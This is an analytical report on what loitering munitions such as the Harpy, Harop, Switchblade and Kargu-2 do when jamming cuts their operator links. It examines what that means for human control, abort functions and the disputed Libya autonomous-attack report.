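# What loitering munitions do when jamming cuts their links, and what this means for human control

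## What a loitering munition can do when its link is jammed

A loitering munition is an uncrewed aircraft with a built-in warhead. It can wait or search over an area before diving into a target, and a successful attack destroys it. The type dates back to the 1980s, when Israel Aerospace Industries developed the Harpy to attack air-defence radars when an air force knew only their approximate location. Since the early 2010s, much of the development has gone into models small enough for a soldier to carry. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) reports that, by one count, the number of producing countries rose from 10 in 2017 to almost 24 by the middle of 2022.

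Many of these weapons depend on a radio link, through which an operator sees the weapon's camera feed and sends it commands. If an enemy jams that link, the weapon follows its fallback, the behaviour that people have set for when its link or navigation fails. Some fallbacks end the attack and others complete it.

### Missiles, drones and the types in between

Gettinger and Holland Michel, in *Loitering Munitions* (2017), treat waiting as a defining trait of these weapons, because time in the air lets the person aiming the weapon decide "when and what to strike". A homing missile allows far less time. In Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, the journalist Kelsey Atherton compares two weapons designed to attack radars. The HARM, a missile, has about four and a half minutes between launch and detonation and a range of about 55 miles. The Harpy, a loitering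 munition, can search for two and a half hours and travel more than 300 miles.

A cruise missile flies to its target under engine power and does not ordinarily wait there. It is usually faster than a loitering munition, with a heavier warhead and better sensors. NATO's glossary counts any self-propelled munition that follows a controlled path through the air as a missile. Missile Matters' *Missiles, Drones, and Missile-Drones*, a primer on classification, notes that a long-range one-way attack drone also meets this definition. The drone has a simpler engine, simpler guidance and a smaller warhead than a cruise missile, but it is cheap enough to launch in large numbers. When its makers add a jet engine and a target-seeking sensor, as Russia has done with some variants, it becomes hard to distinguish from a cruise missile.

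A one-way attack drone, in the narrow sense, is an expendable armed aircraft that usually flies to fixed coordinates and spends little or no time waiting over the target area. Usage varies, however, and Drone Wars UK's *Small drones, big problem* treats loitering munitions as one kind of one-way attack drone. *Clear Warning*, a 2026 commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, objects to the term "one-way attack drone" and calls the Iranian Shahed-136 a loitering munition, although that aircraft flies to its target by satellite navigation. A weapon's label is therefore a poor guide to how jamming will affect it.

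A loitering munition can keep flying when its link drops because an onboard computer flies it. An executive at AeroVironment, which makes the American Switchblade, explained in 2020 that the operator only indicates what the camera should look at and the computer flies the aircraft there. A basic first-person-view drone loses its pilot when the link drops, since the pilot flies it by watching live video from its nose camera. The US Congressional Budget Office's *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* describes how Russia and Ukraine have armed these small aircraft and fly them into vehicles, bunkers and soldiers.

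### Commands, video and satellite navigation

A loitering munition in flight may rely on three signals. It receives commands from a control station, often a rugged laptop or tablet, and sends video back. These two signals make up the link. The third is a satellite-navigation signal, such as GPS, which lets the weapon work out where it is.

Few weapons need all three at every moment. Aviram (2025), in *Loitering Munitions (Explosive UAVs)*, an analysis for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, lists the radio link as mandatory only for camera-guided weapons, because a person has to pick out the target. Weapons that home on radar emissions or fly to satellite coordinates can do without a link. The signals can also partly replace each other. The Israeli company Aeronautics advertises its Orbiter 1K as fully operational in areas without GPS, and an operator can make up for lost satellite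 navigation by steering from the camera picture. A weapon that has lost its link but has good satellite reception can still fly to coordinates. To be sure of stopping it, an enemy has to attack both the link and satellite navigation. Russian units did so early in the invasion of Ukraine. A study that Aviram cites credited them with downing about 90% of Ukrainian uncrewed aircraft in March and April 2022, mostly by jamming GPS and the data link. That figure covers uncrewed aircraft in general, not only loitering munitions.

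Jamming drowns out a signal with noise so that the receiver cannot pick it out. Commands and video can fail separately, because noise at the weapon's end blocks commands while noise at the operator's end blocks video. An operator may therefore still see the target but be unable to call off the attack, or may still be able to send an abort command without seeing what the weapon is about to hit. Terrain can also block the link, since small types such as the Switchblade and the Turkish Kargu-2 need a line of sight to the control station.

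Spoofing means sending false signals in place of the true ones. A weapon with spoofed satellite navigation computes a wrong position and steers by it. Software can detect the gap in the signal that jamming leaves and start a fallback, but good spoofing leaves no gap, so the weapon may carry on with its ordinary plan in the wrong place without ever starting a fallback. Atherton warns that an enemy who feeds false data to a loitering munition could make it crash away from its target, or possibly send it back to where it came from.

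### The fallbacks

An ordinary small drone usually stops being a threat when it loses its link. The Congressional Budget Office says it may return to its base, fly to another preset place, or hover, any of which would remove the threat to a military base. In the same report, the office says that jamming the link has no effect on a drone that follows programmed waypoints or trails a fibre-optic cable. Purpose-built weapons have more possible fallbacks, and in four of the seven listed below, the attack goes ahead.

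| Fallback | Who chose the target, and when | Can anyone stop the attack while the link is down? |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the link to return | An operator may have marked one already; otherwise nobody has yet | No attack takes place while the weapon waits |
| Go back | No target | No attack to stop |
| Self-destruct or crash harmlessly | No target | No attack to stop |
| Follow the planned route to a fixed target | A person, before launch | No |
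| Stay on a locked target | An operator, in flight, before the signal failed | No |
| Go to a secondary target | A person, before launch | No |
| Search for a target of opportunity | People set the type of target and the area before launch; software selects the individual object in flight | No |

A weapon that waits for its link to return keeps flying, typically in a circle. Burak Oktenli, in a commentary for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes a weapon that has lost its permission to attack but may still navigate, keep track of an object, reposition or head for a designated area. He worries that if the software restores full permission at the first clean signal, an enemy can gain some influence over when the weapon may attack by switching a jammer on and off. He proposes that permissions lapse at once and return only after good evidence has held for a while. Any weapon that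 waits also needs another fallback for when its battery or fuel runs low. A Switchblade stays up for about 15 minutes and an Israeli Harop for up to six hours.

Some types can return to their crews. Bode and Watts note that crews can in some cases recover a weapon that has not detonated, though Gettinger and Holland Michel describe loitering munitions as not intended to be recovered after a mission. The return flight needs navigation, so a jammer that blocks satellite signals along with the link may disrupt it. Another concern is that a returning weapon brings a live warhead back to the people who launched it.

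Many loitering munitions let the operator abort an attack in flight, which manufacturers call a wave-off. In some models, the operator can also ditch the aircraft harmlessly. The operator sends these commands over the link, so they cannot get through once jamming has cut it. The munition can then abort only if its software automatically ends the flight after losing contact, and the harm done by the crash depends on what is below.

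A weapon that follows its planned route to a fixed target behaves much like a small cruise missile. Bode and Watts make the same comparison for loitering munitions with preset coordinates. A person chose the target before launch, possibly hours earlier. The coordinates of a bridge or a fuel depot will still be right, but they give no information about who is crossing the bridge when the weapon arrives.

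With target lock, the operator chooses the target much closer to the impact. The operator marks an object in the camera image, software follows it, and the weapon can keep steering towards it after the signal is lost. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes video from a Ukrainian first-person-view drone, reportedly intercepted by Russian forces, in which the drone loses its signal several times on the way in. The article presents onboard guidance to a locked target as a possible cheaper alternative to fibre-optic cable. One video can show that the function exists, but not how often it hits the right target.

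Sending a weapon to a secondary target resembles having it follow the planned route, because a person chose the target before launch. But interference now determines which of two attacks takes place. Whoever plans the mission has to judge both attacks in advance, even though nobody can know at launch when the second would happen or in what circumstances.

Searching for a target of opportunity leaves the most to software. People decide what kind of object the weapon may attack and where, and software compares sensor readings with that description until something matches. The Harpy normally works this way, so jamming its link would change little. The person launching it decides to destroy any enemy radar within a general area and time, and the weapon's software selects the particular radar. If the radar switches off, the Harpy can break off its dive and resume circling. A weapon used this way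 fits the usual description of an autonomous weapon system, one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A weapon that stays locked on a target normally does not fit this description, because a person selected the target.

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, use "last mile" autonomy to describe two different arrangements for this final stretch. In one, the weapon always makes the final selection, within narrow limits set by people. In the other, autonomy is used only if the operator loses contact. They call this second arrangement a "fail-safe" because it lets the mission succeed despite interference. In most engineering, the word means nearly the reverse. A fail-safe railway brake, for example, stops the train when the pressure drops. A weapon that loses its link and crashes in an empty field is fail-safe in this usual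 sense, while one that carries on is fail-safe only in that it protects the mission.

The fallback a particular weapon uses is often not public. Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions from open sources but could not establish whether or when forces operate even the well-documented Harpy and Harop in autonomous or manual modes. A brochure that advertises operation under jamming may be describing any of the last four rows of the table, which differ in who or what chooses the target.

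### How onboard guidance replaces a signal, and how it errs

Any fallback that involves flying somewhere requires onboard equipment to replace the missing signal. Aviram divides a flight into midcourse navigation, which brings the weapon to the target area, and terminal guidance, which brings it onto the target. Inertial sensors and image matching are used mainly for midcourse navigation, while target lock and object recognition are used for terminal guidance.

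Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation. Starting from the last known position, the computer adds up these measurements to estimate where the weapon is. An enemy cannot jam this method by radio, because the sensors receive no outside signal. But small errors accumulate and the estimate drifts. An unnoticed speed error of half a metre per second puts it 300 metres out after ten minutes.

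To correct the drift, the weapon can estimate its position by matching its camera's view of the ground to images loaded before launch. Snow, darkness, smoke or recent destruction can make the ground look different from the images, and open water or uniform fields may have no features to match. If the software finds no match, the weapon has only its inertial estimate. A false match is worse because the weapon then corrects its course towards the wrong place.

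Target lock replaces the operator's steering in the last part of the flight. In its simple form, it follows a patch of the image from one frame to the next without checking what the object is. If a targeted vehicle passes behind trees or close to a similar-looking vehicle, the lock can break or shift to the wrong one. Armies know about this problem. A US Army programme that Gettinger and Holland Michel describe sought a small weapon that could track targets in cluttered surroundings and also let operators call off its attack.

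Object recognition software replaces a person's judgement about whether something is a legitimate kind of target. The software, trained on example images, labels what the camera sees, and the weapon acts on the label. In an article published by Brookings, Atherton describes how this can go wrong. The camera can falter in unusual weather. The recognition software can mislabel an object, for example by mistaking a tree for a person or the reverse. The steering program can misjudge the distance even when the label is right. People can also cause such errors deliberately. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee put a little tape on a 35 mph road sign and got a Tesla in self-driving mode to speed up to 85 mph.

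Without test results, the amount of training data is weak evidence of how reliable such software is. The makers of the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, advertise an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 frames. That is about nine and a quarter hours of film at 24 frames a second, or less than four hours at 60. Wood and colleagues doubt that this is enough for software that will probably kill people. Their comparison with film is a little unfair, as they partly concede, because carefully chosen stills vary far more than neighbouring frames of a film.

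The number of weapons that rely on target recognition is changing. In early 2023 Bode and Watts found references to artificial intelligence for only two of the 24 weapons they studied, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Kargu-2. Aviram wrote in June 2025 that camera-guided weapons needed a person up to the moment of lock-on, and expected affordable target recognition to remove that need. Jamming is one reason for the move toward target recognition. AeroVironment's chief executive has said that more autonomy will reduce the effect of electronic countermeasures on the company's weapons.

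Wood and colleagues think the problems of last-mile autonomy are mostly reliability, predictability and mistaken targets. If so, better sensors and more testing would remove most of them. Bode and Watts worry that the larger the area and the longer the time in which a weapon may search, the less a commander can foresee where and when it will strike. Better recognition would not remove this problem, because a correctly recognised tank may be standing beside a hospital. Their argument is stronger for weapons that search, but for a weapon holding a locked target over the last few hundred metres, reliability is probably most of the problem.

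### Control before launch and control in flight

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020), a study of US policy, distinguishes control by design from "finger on the button" control. People settle control by design before an engagement, trusting that the weapon will behave as they expect. An operator exercises "finger on the button" control during the engagement, as a safeguard in case the weapon behaves unexpectedly.

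Firlej and Taeihagh describe two imaginary weapons. In both, people set the terms and software makes the final decision on a specific target. Nobody can intervene after that decision with Weapon A, while an operator can override Weapon B, but only within a very short time. Firlej and Taeihagh ask whether so short a window really puts Weapon B under human control. They do not discuss jamming, which would cut the operator's link to Weapon B and make it work like Weapon A. A weapon can therefore move from one category to the other in flight, with no change to its hardware or software.

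Bode and Watts list four points at which the Harop's operator can step in: choosing the area where it will circle, redirecting it during the flight, inspecting the target by camera before authorising an attack, and calling off the attack if the situation changes. The operator chooses the area before launch but needs the link for the other three, so jamming can remove them.

Some limits on a loitering munition survive jamming. Two reports in 2020, one by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute with the Red Cross and one by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, divided human control into three parts: technical limits, such as on the types of target the weapon may attack; situational limits, such as on where and for how long it may operate; and the operator's own supervision and decisions. Jamming can cut off supervision but leave the technical and situational limits in place, provided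 that the weapon can still determine its position. A geographical boundary does little to restrict a weapon if an enemy has spoofed its satellite navigation.

Control in flight is not always better than limits set in advance. A US delegation told a United Nations expert group that an operator exercises little judgement by reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes the system recommends, and that people can exercise judgement through automation. A carefully drawn limit that sends a weapon into the ground after ten seconds without contact may protect civilians better than a tired operator with poor information. But a limit covers only the situations that the people who set it foresaw, and the operator is there to handle the rest. The US Air Force faced this choice with the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, a loitering munition of the 1990s meant to hunt mobile missile launchers. It dropped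 the programme in the early 2000s because it judged the lack of human oversight too great a risk.

### How a human decision ages

When a weapon attacks without a link, the last human decision about the target is always some seconds, minutes or hours old. A short calculation gives an idea of how much that matters. Suppose the link fails when the weapon is a distance *d* from its target and flying straight towards it at speed *v*. The remaining flight takes *d / v*. If the target can move at speed *u*, it can by then have moved

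*r = u × d / v*

in any direction, so it may be anywhere within a circle of area π*r*².

If a weapon flying at 30 metres per second loses its link 3 kilometres from a vehicle that can drive at 10 metres per second, it needs 100 seconds to reach the vehicle's last known position. By then the vehicle can have moved 1 kilometre in any direction, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 3.1 square kilometres. If the link fails 300 metres away, the weapon needs 10 seconds, the vehicle can have moved 100 metres, and the area is about 0.03 square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the time, so reducing the distance to a tenth reduces the area to a hundredth.

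A faster weapon also gives the vehicle less time to move. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres per second covers the 3 kilometres in 12 seconds, and the same vehicle could then be anywhere within about 0.05 square kilometres. Loitering munitions fly slowly so that they can wait and look, which gives the vehicle more time to move after it was last seen. If a weapon circles for ten minutes after losing its link, the vehicle can have gone 6 kilometres and could be anywhere within about 113 square kilometres, an area too large to be useful as a target location.

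These figures are upper limits, because vehicles keep to roads and many targets do not move. With target lock, the weapon follows the vehicle, so it does not need to predict the vehicle's position. But the formula covers only where the target is, and an operator watching the video would also look at the target's surroundings. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 150 metres in the 100 seconds of the first case and 15 metres in the 10 seconds of the second. A lock keeps the weapon on the vehicle even if that person has just reached it.

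## Calling off an attack with Harpy, Harop and Switchblade

The basic Harpy homes on radar emissions, needs no link after launch, and has no operator who can call off its attack. The Harop and the Switchblade send their camera picture to an operator, who can abort if someone walks up to a targeted vehicle, provided the command reaches the weapon in time. Their makers advertise this ability as a way to avoid harming bystanders, but publish very little about what either weapon does when the link goes down.

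### The Harpy

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) sells the Harpy as a fire-and-forget weapon. IAI's *HARPY* (2025), a sales brochure, calls it "fully autonomous and independent". IAI's product page says a crew can launch it without knowing where the target is. Bode and Watts describe how it attacks. Before launch, the crew sets the area to search and the radar frequencies that count as a match. The Harpy flies to the area along a programmed route or by satellite navigation, then circles while its receiver checks for those frequencies. When it picks up a match, it dives on the source without needing an operator's approval.

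Both the Harpy and the HARM missile steer themselves onto radars, but the Harpy has the reputation for autonomy, largely because it searches for longer. The Brookings article gives search times of 2.5 hours for the Harpy and 4.5 minutes for the HARM, so the Harpy has some 33 times as long to come across something that matches. Atherton takes the distinction from the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who treats homing missiles as semi-autonomous because a person directs them and they then have little time to find a target. Scharre defines fully autonomous weapons as those that search for targets, decide to attack and attack without anyone being able to intervene.

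Newer Harpys, though, can fly for nine hours, according to Bode and Watts, or 120 times as long as the HARM. In that time, a radar unit can move or a ceasefire can begin. Bode and Watts also report that IAI developed a datalink for the Harpy in the early 2000s so that an operator could designate targets remotely, so crews may be able to intervene with some versions. If jamming cut that datalink, the Harpy would presumably still be able to attack.

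Atherton compares anti-radar loitering munitions to airborne mines, since both react to whatever sets off their sensors. The comparison fits how targets are chosen, but a military radar is much easier to tell from a civilian object than a soldier's footstep is from a farmer's. Bode and Watts similarly point out that armoured vehicles are rarely in civilian use, whereas the status of a bridge or a person can change. Restricting a weapon to radars therefore makes it less likely to attack the wrong kind of object.

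IAI does not explain in its brochure or on its product page what the Harpy does if no radar appears. Bode and Watts discuss only the case of a radar that transmits and then switches off. The Harpy eventually runs out of fuel and has to come down with its warhead, which Gettinger and Holland Michel list at 32 kilograms for the original model. Atherton mentions that some loitering munitions can land inert and fly again, but does not name the Harpy among them.

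### The Harop

The Harop has a camera, and its operator can redirect it, inspect a target and call off an attack. According to IAI's description, which Bode and Watts quote, the operator picks the target, and the weapon itself tracks it and dives on it. After an abort, the operator can attack again with the same aircraft. IAI presents the abort as a way to avoid collateral damage.

IAI's *HAROP* (2025), the current brochure, gives an endurance of nine hours and addresses jamming in one sentence: the Harop "overcomes challenges in communication with its immunity to GNSS jamming". GNSS is the general term for satellite-navigation systems such as GPS. The sentence confuses satellite navigation with the communication link. A weapon that is immune to GNSS jamming can still determine its position, but an abort command travels over the link, and IAI makes no claim there about the link. IAI also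 doesn't state what the Harop does when the link fails.

IAI lists "autonomous platform operation" among the Harop's features, so the aircraft can probably keep circling without commands. It tracks a chosen target by itself, so it can probably also finish a dive that an operator has started. But IAI could equally have programmed it to break off the dive if the link is lost, and the brochure does not make clear which it chose.

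The gap matters more for the Mini Harpy, which IAI announced in February 2019. It weighs 50 kilograms and carries both a radar receiver and a camera. Janes reported that, at the announcement, IAI said operators would have control "up to the last moment" and could stop an attack at any stage. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) advertises automatic search and engagement alongside a "man in the loop", and IAI's product page lists supervised and fully autonomous operation as options. These claims are consistent if they refer to different modes. IAI does not explain whether the mode can change in flight, or whether losing the link would change it. If losing the link made a supervised weapon autonomous, an enemy could cause that change by jamming it.

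### The Switchblade

AeroVironment markets the abort even more prominently. Its datasheet, *Switchblade 300 Block 20 Precision Loitering Munition*, lists a "patented wave-off feature". In Defense Advancement's *AeroVironment Unveils New Loitering Missile System*, the company promises that an operator of the larger Switchblade 600 can cancel an attack within seconds of impact. It also describes an arming sequence that requires a person to confirm the target.

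AeroVironment's *Multimode unmanned aerial vehicle*, a patent document that builds on applications from 2009, explains the reasoning behind the feature. A guided bomb or missile has less and less room to change course as it nears its target, but a small powered aircraft can pull out of its dive, climb back to where it was circling and try again. AeroVironment also expects operators to start some dives only to get a closer view through the camera, without meaning to finish them.

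In AeroVironment's patent, a dive can be aborted by a command over the link or by onboard software that detects an abrupt change in the camera picture, such as a helicopter passing between the weapon and the target. Jamming cannot block the software's abort, but the software only checks whether the view has changed and cannot judge whether the attack is still acceptable. It might not respond to someone walking up to a truck, which alters only a small part of the picture, but might abort because of a smoke screen in an empty field. A patent shows only that a company has thought of a function, so the Switchblades now in service may not have this one.

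In its *Request for Information for the Lethal Miniature Aerial Munition System (LMAMS)* (2013), the US Army wanted the operator to be able to abort, redirect the weapon, arm or disarm it, and detonate the warhead by command. It also wanted someone to identify the target before launch. But once the operator has selected a target in the final phase, "no further operator input shall be required". In another request for the same class of weapon, summarised by Defence Blog, the Army called for "man-in-the-loop flight" to the target area, rather than the autonomous flight in the 2013 request.

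GlobalSecurity's *Switchblade* lists later requirements, dated January 2022. The operator must be able to call off the attack as late as four seconds before impact, and the weapon must then disarm automatically. The operator must also be able to recognise people by day from at least 250 metres away. Together with the listed speeds of the Switchblade 300, these requirements give a rough idea of how long an operator might have. At its top speed of 100 miles per hour, the weapon covers 250 metres in about 5.6 seconds. The last four are too late for an abort, which leaves 1.6 seconds to recognise a person and react. At the cruising speed of 63 miles per hour, the operator has 4.9 seconds. The Army would prefer recognition from 500 metres, which would allow between 7 and 14 seconds. A real camera may well exceed the minimum, but on these numbers, losing the link for a few seconds during the final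 approach is enough to prevent an abort. The weapon is then flying low, where terrain is more likely to block the link, and is close to any jammer that protects the target.

The Army also relies on the abort when it argues for buying these weapons. DefenseScoop's *Army awards deal to AV for new Switchblade 400 kamikaze drone* (2026) reports that the Army gave AeroVironment a prototype agreement for a newer model in 2026, and includes passages from the Army's budget documents. In those documents, the Army argues that soldiers could abort if an enemy used human shields, and could attack targets that it would once have ruled out because other weapons would do too much damage around them. Part of that argument depends on the small warhead, which works the same with or without a link. But if a commander approves a strike near civilians because the operator can still stop it, the approval depends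 on the link. A commander who expects jamming ought to judge the strike as though there were no abort.

None of these Army documents sets a rule for what the weapon should do if it loses its link. The 2022 requirements include a link that resists electronic warfare (jamming, spoofing and related methods) and a self-destruct function that the operator can command, which also needs the link. On its product page, *Switchblade 600 Block 2*, AeroVironment promises "mission success despite jamming" and credits this to a networked radio link and encrypted GPS. The new Switchblades also carry recognition software that, according to Seapower, can track people and vehicles even where communications are poor. AeroVironment does not explain on the product page what the weapon does if the link fails completely.

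### Whether the attack stops when the link does

When a weapon relies on an abort command, the attack goes ahead unless the operator calls it off, so a jammer that blocks the command lets the attack continue. A designer could reverse this by making the weapon break off unless it keeps receiving a signal from the operator, so that jamming would cause an abort.

The Army's 2013 wording suggests the veto, because the operator need do nothing more after selecting a target. It does not settle the question, since software could check the link and break off the attack without the operator's input. AeroVironment's arming sequence is different because the operator consents once. A Switchblade that lost its link before that step presumably could not complete an attack, but nobody could remotely disarm one that lost its link afterwards.

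The obvious military objection to breaking off whenever the signal stops is that an enemy could then defeat every attack with a jammer alone. Manufacturers prefer to offer a link that is hard to jam, which is a reasonable but partial answer. An abort command also needs far less data than live video, so it may get through when the video does not, but an operator who can't see the video has little basis for deciding to send it.

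Some aborts can therefore still work when the link is jammed. The Harpy can break off when a radar goes quiet, and AeroVironment's patent describes a weapon that breaks off when its view changes. Both respond to changes that a designer specified in advance. The abort that the makers advertise as a protection for bystanders depends on a person noticing something that nobody specified, so it is lost when jamming cuts the link.

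### Performance under jamming

Most of the evidence about the Switchblade comes from Ukraine, and it conflicts. DroneXL's *Why Are $400 Ukrainian Drones Beating $100,000 American Switchblades?* (2025), which draws on reporting by The Economist, says that both the 300 and the 600 struggled against Russian jamming and spoofing. It cites Yuriy Borovyk, a Ukrainian drone developer, who said Switchblades glitched under jamming and did little damage. DefenseMirror's *Small American-made Drones Fail in Ukraine* (2024) summarises a similar Wall Street Journal account of small American drones, published in April 2024.

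AeroVironment objected within days. Its *Switchblade's Success in Ukraine* (2024) states that thousands of the company's systems were completing their missions in Ukraine "in the most demanding electronic warfare conditions". That total covers all the company's uncrewed systems there, with no separate figure for Switchblades. Ukrainian developers compete with American ones for the same orders, so both sides have a commercial interest.

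The US Army's purchases don't clearly show how it rates the Switchblade. The National Interest's *Switchblade* reports that Ukraine used the weapon less as Russian air defences and electronic warfare improved, and that the Army decided in April 2023 to buy no more of the 300 model. In August 2024, however, the Army awarded AeroVironment a contract for nearly $1 billion that included variants of the 300, according to DefenseScoop.

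DefenseMirror's *Aerovironment Switchblade-600 Drones Downed over Ukraine* (2024) provides weaker evidence, republishing a pro-Russian Telegram channel's pictures of a fallen Switchblade 600. The channel blamed GPS jamming because the hull showed no visible damage from a weapon. However, a flat battery, a motor failure or a deliberate harmless landing after the link dropped could also have left the hull intact. The other accounts are ambiguous too. "Glitched" could describe a weapon that aborted as designed, and a completed mission could mean either that the link held or that the weapon finished without it.

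The Harop's best-known use was in Azerbaijan's 2020 war with Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh. Hikmet Hajiyev, an adviser to Azerbaijan's president, praised its performance. Atherton credits Azerbaijan's loitering munitions with destroying Armenia's older air defences, which left tanks and other heavy equipment exposed. But he does not separate the Harop from other types or discuss what happened when Armenian forces jammed them, and success against old air defences is weak evidence of how the Harop's link performs under jamming.

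The Harop appeared in the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. On 8 May Pakistan's military announced that it had brought down 25 Harops launched by India, some by electronic means and some with weapons fire. India's defence ministry said that its forces had attacked air-defence radars at several places in Pakistan and neutralised an air-defence system at Lahore. Both accounts could be true, since an attacker can lose 25 cheap aircraft and still destroy a valuable radar. Pakistan's total did not separate the electronic losses from the others. If some Harops fell because Pakistan jammed their satellite navigation, that would count against IAI's claim that the Harop is immune to such jamming. If Pakistan jammed the link, the losses would suggest that at least some Harops do not carry on alone when they lose it, a point the brochure leaves open.

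### The Bode and Watts study

Bode and Watts published their study in May 2023 in collaboration with Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for limits on weapons. They had earlier studied air-defence systems and wanted to know whether decades of automation in loitering munitions had changed how much control people have over individual attacks.

The first part of the study is the open-source catalogue, which records the automated and autonomous functions of 24 loitering munitions acquired by at least 16 states. The second part covers how forces used such weapons in the Libyan civil war (including the reported Kargu-2 attack), in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, and in Ukraine from February 2022.

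Manufacturers say that the operator decides, and Bode and Watts largely accept this as a description of how companies advertise their weapons. In most of the advertised systems, the operator approves each strike, watches through a two-way link and can call it off. Bode and Watts conclude that a weapon used this way does not fit neatly into the category of autonomous weapon systems. But they doubt the quality of the operator's decisions, and argue that human control risks becoming "more nominal than meaningful" under some conditions. A soldier who carries a small loitering munition in a backpack may have to approve a strike while under fire. An operator may also trust the software's suggestion too readily, which psychologists call automation bias, or have too many aircraft to watch. The Polish company WB Group claims that one person can control up to ten of its Warmate munitions at once.

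Bode and Watts are also concerned that many of these weapons appear able to find and attack a target without approval. If so, armies require the operator's approval by choice, and the weapons would work without it. They quote an AeroVironment official who said in 2023 that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today", and cite suggestions that the war in Ukraine could prompt the necessary software changes. Jamming gives armies a practical reason to make those changes, because a weapon that needs approval cannot attack if jamming blocks the signal.

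The catalogue shows how close to civilians this could happen. Of the 24 weapons, 14 can target people, and companies advertise 18 for use in populated urban areas. Those designed to attack people or armoured vehicles have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. Bode and Watts point out that a weapon with a range of 50 kilometres could strike anywhere within that radius, an area of about 7,850 square kilometres, and they liken this to the scatter of inaccurate explosive weapons. The comparison seems overdrawn for a Switchblade with a working link, because the operator may not know at launch where it will strike but does choose the place before it strikes. The comparison is much more convincing for the Harpy, or for any camera-guided weapon set to keep searching after it loses its link to the operator.

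Bode and Watts write that the gaps in open sources have "a fundamental impact" on what anyone can know about human control in practice. Much of the public information comes from companies, which have reason to stress autonomy to buyers who worry about jamming and to stress the operator to everyone else. A catalogue of functions cannot show how often operators abort, how long they look at a target before approving it, or what a weapon did after its link failed. Armies may have such records, but few outsiders see them. Bode and Watts therefore infer from design and advertised use that control has already declined, and they usually signal the inference by writing that automation "appears" to have reduced it.

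Bode and Watts recommend that states adopt a legally binding treaty. It would preserve direct human assessment of each target in real time and limit how long and over what area a loitering munition may operate. States would keep machine learning and other unpredictable software out of targeting functions. States would also not use loitering munitions as autonomous weapon systems in populated areas, would ban autonomous attacks on people, and would restrict autonomous targeting to objects that are military by nature. Bode and Watts also want governments to publish more about how operators control these weapons and how they are trained.

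Of these proposals, limits on time, area and type of target can still apply after a weapon loses its link, but real-time assessment needs the link. Read strictly, the recommendation for real-time assessment would require a Harop or Switchblade to break off when its link fails, except perhaps in the last seconds of a dive on a target that the operator has just checked. Bode and Watts do not spell this out, and none of their recommendations addresses what a weapon should do when it loses contact. Their call for openness could cover this if governments disclosed each weapon's fallback behaviour along with the details of operator control and training.

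## The reported autonomous attack by Kargu-2 drones in Libya

The most widely cited report of a loitering munition attacking people without an operator comes from Libya's civil war. It rests on one paragraph of a 548-page report that the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors the country's arms embargo, sent to the Security Council (*Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya*, S/2021/229). The Panel had good evidence that the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, was in Libya, but it published no evidence of how a crew carried out any particular attack.

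The Kargu-2 is a four-rotor drone with a warhead, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM. Bode and Watts report that it weighs 7 kilograms, has a range of 10 kilometres and can fly for 30 minutes.

### The Panel's account

At the end of 2019 the forces of General Khalifa Haftar controlled the routes into Tripoli, while the UN-recognised Government of National Accord held the city. Turkey signed a military agreement with the government that November and then supplied it with air defences, artillery, drones and advisers. In March 2020 the government went on the offensive, and Haftar's forces fell back.

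According to the Panel, uncrewed combat aircraft or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" then "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. The Panel said the autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the ...", which it summed up as "fire, forget and find".

This wording is ambiguous. The "or" makes it unclear which kind of aircraft attacked which convoy. "Remotely engaged" could describe an operator steering the drone by video. The sentence about programming describes a class of weapons and names the Kargu-2 as an example. The Panel also listed an Israeli Harpy, which needs no link to attack, among the arms that reached the government's side, so the sentence may partly describe other weapons, though the Panel does not say so.

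The Panel gave no date, place or number for these attacks. Later writers usually date them to March 2020, when the offensive began. The Signal's *Terminators* (2025) gives 27 March, but that is the day Libya's prime minister announced the offensive. The Panel says elsewhere in its report that the operation began on 23 March.

A footnote lists the sources for the Panel's whole discussion of how the war changed: confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, two published papers, the Panel's own analysis and social media commentary. It does not link any of them to the sentence about programming, probably because the mode in which crews used the drone made no difference to the Panel's finding that Turkey had broken the embargo. For that finding, the Panel had to show that Turkey supplied the drone.

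### Presence, capability, use and deaths

The story combines four claims, each with weaker evidence than the one before: that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, that it could attack without a link, that crews set it to do so, and that it killed someone in that mode.

There is little reason to doubt that the drone was in Libya. The Panel recorded its transfer as a Turkish violation of the embargo and devoted an annex to it. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* also reports that remnants of a Kargu-2 were found there. The Panel says it identified the transfer on 27 May 2020, two months after the offensive began. Crews could have been using the drone for weeks by then, but the date does not show that they were.

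The evidence that the Kargu-2 could attack without a link comes mainly from STM, its manufacturer. Bode and Watts collected the company's earlier marketing, which offered "both autonomous and manual modes". A promotional video from April 2018 advertised the ability to "autonomously fire-and-forget through entry of the target coordinates". The video also appears to show the drone identifying a parked pick-up truck, which it then hits. The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* reports that STM also claimed the drone uses machine learning to select and engage targets.

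A munition can fly to coordinates or select a target without "data connectivity", so the Panel's phrase could describe either ability. Only the word "find" suggests target selection.

STM described the drone differently after the Panel's report drew attention. In June 2021 its chief executive said the drone could not select a target and attack "unless an operator pushes the button". He said the company's autonomous technology was mostly for navigation and for telling apart people, animals and vehicles. According to EurAsian Times, he also said the operator can cancel at any time before the strike. He did not explain what happens if jamming blocks the cancel command. In a press release that July, STM said the drone's autonomy was for "navigational purposes only", though it continued to advertise an automatic target recognition system.

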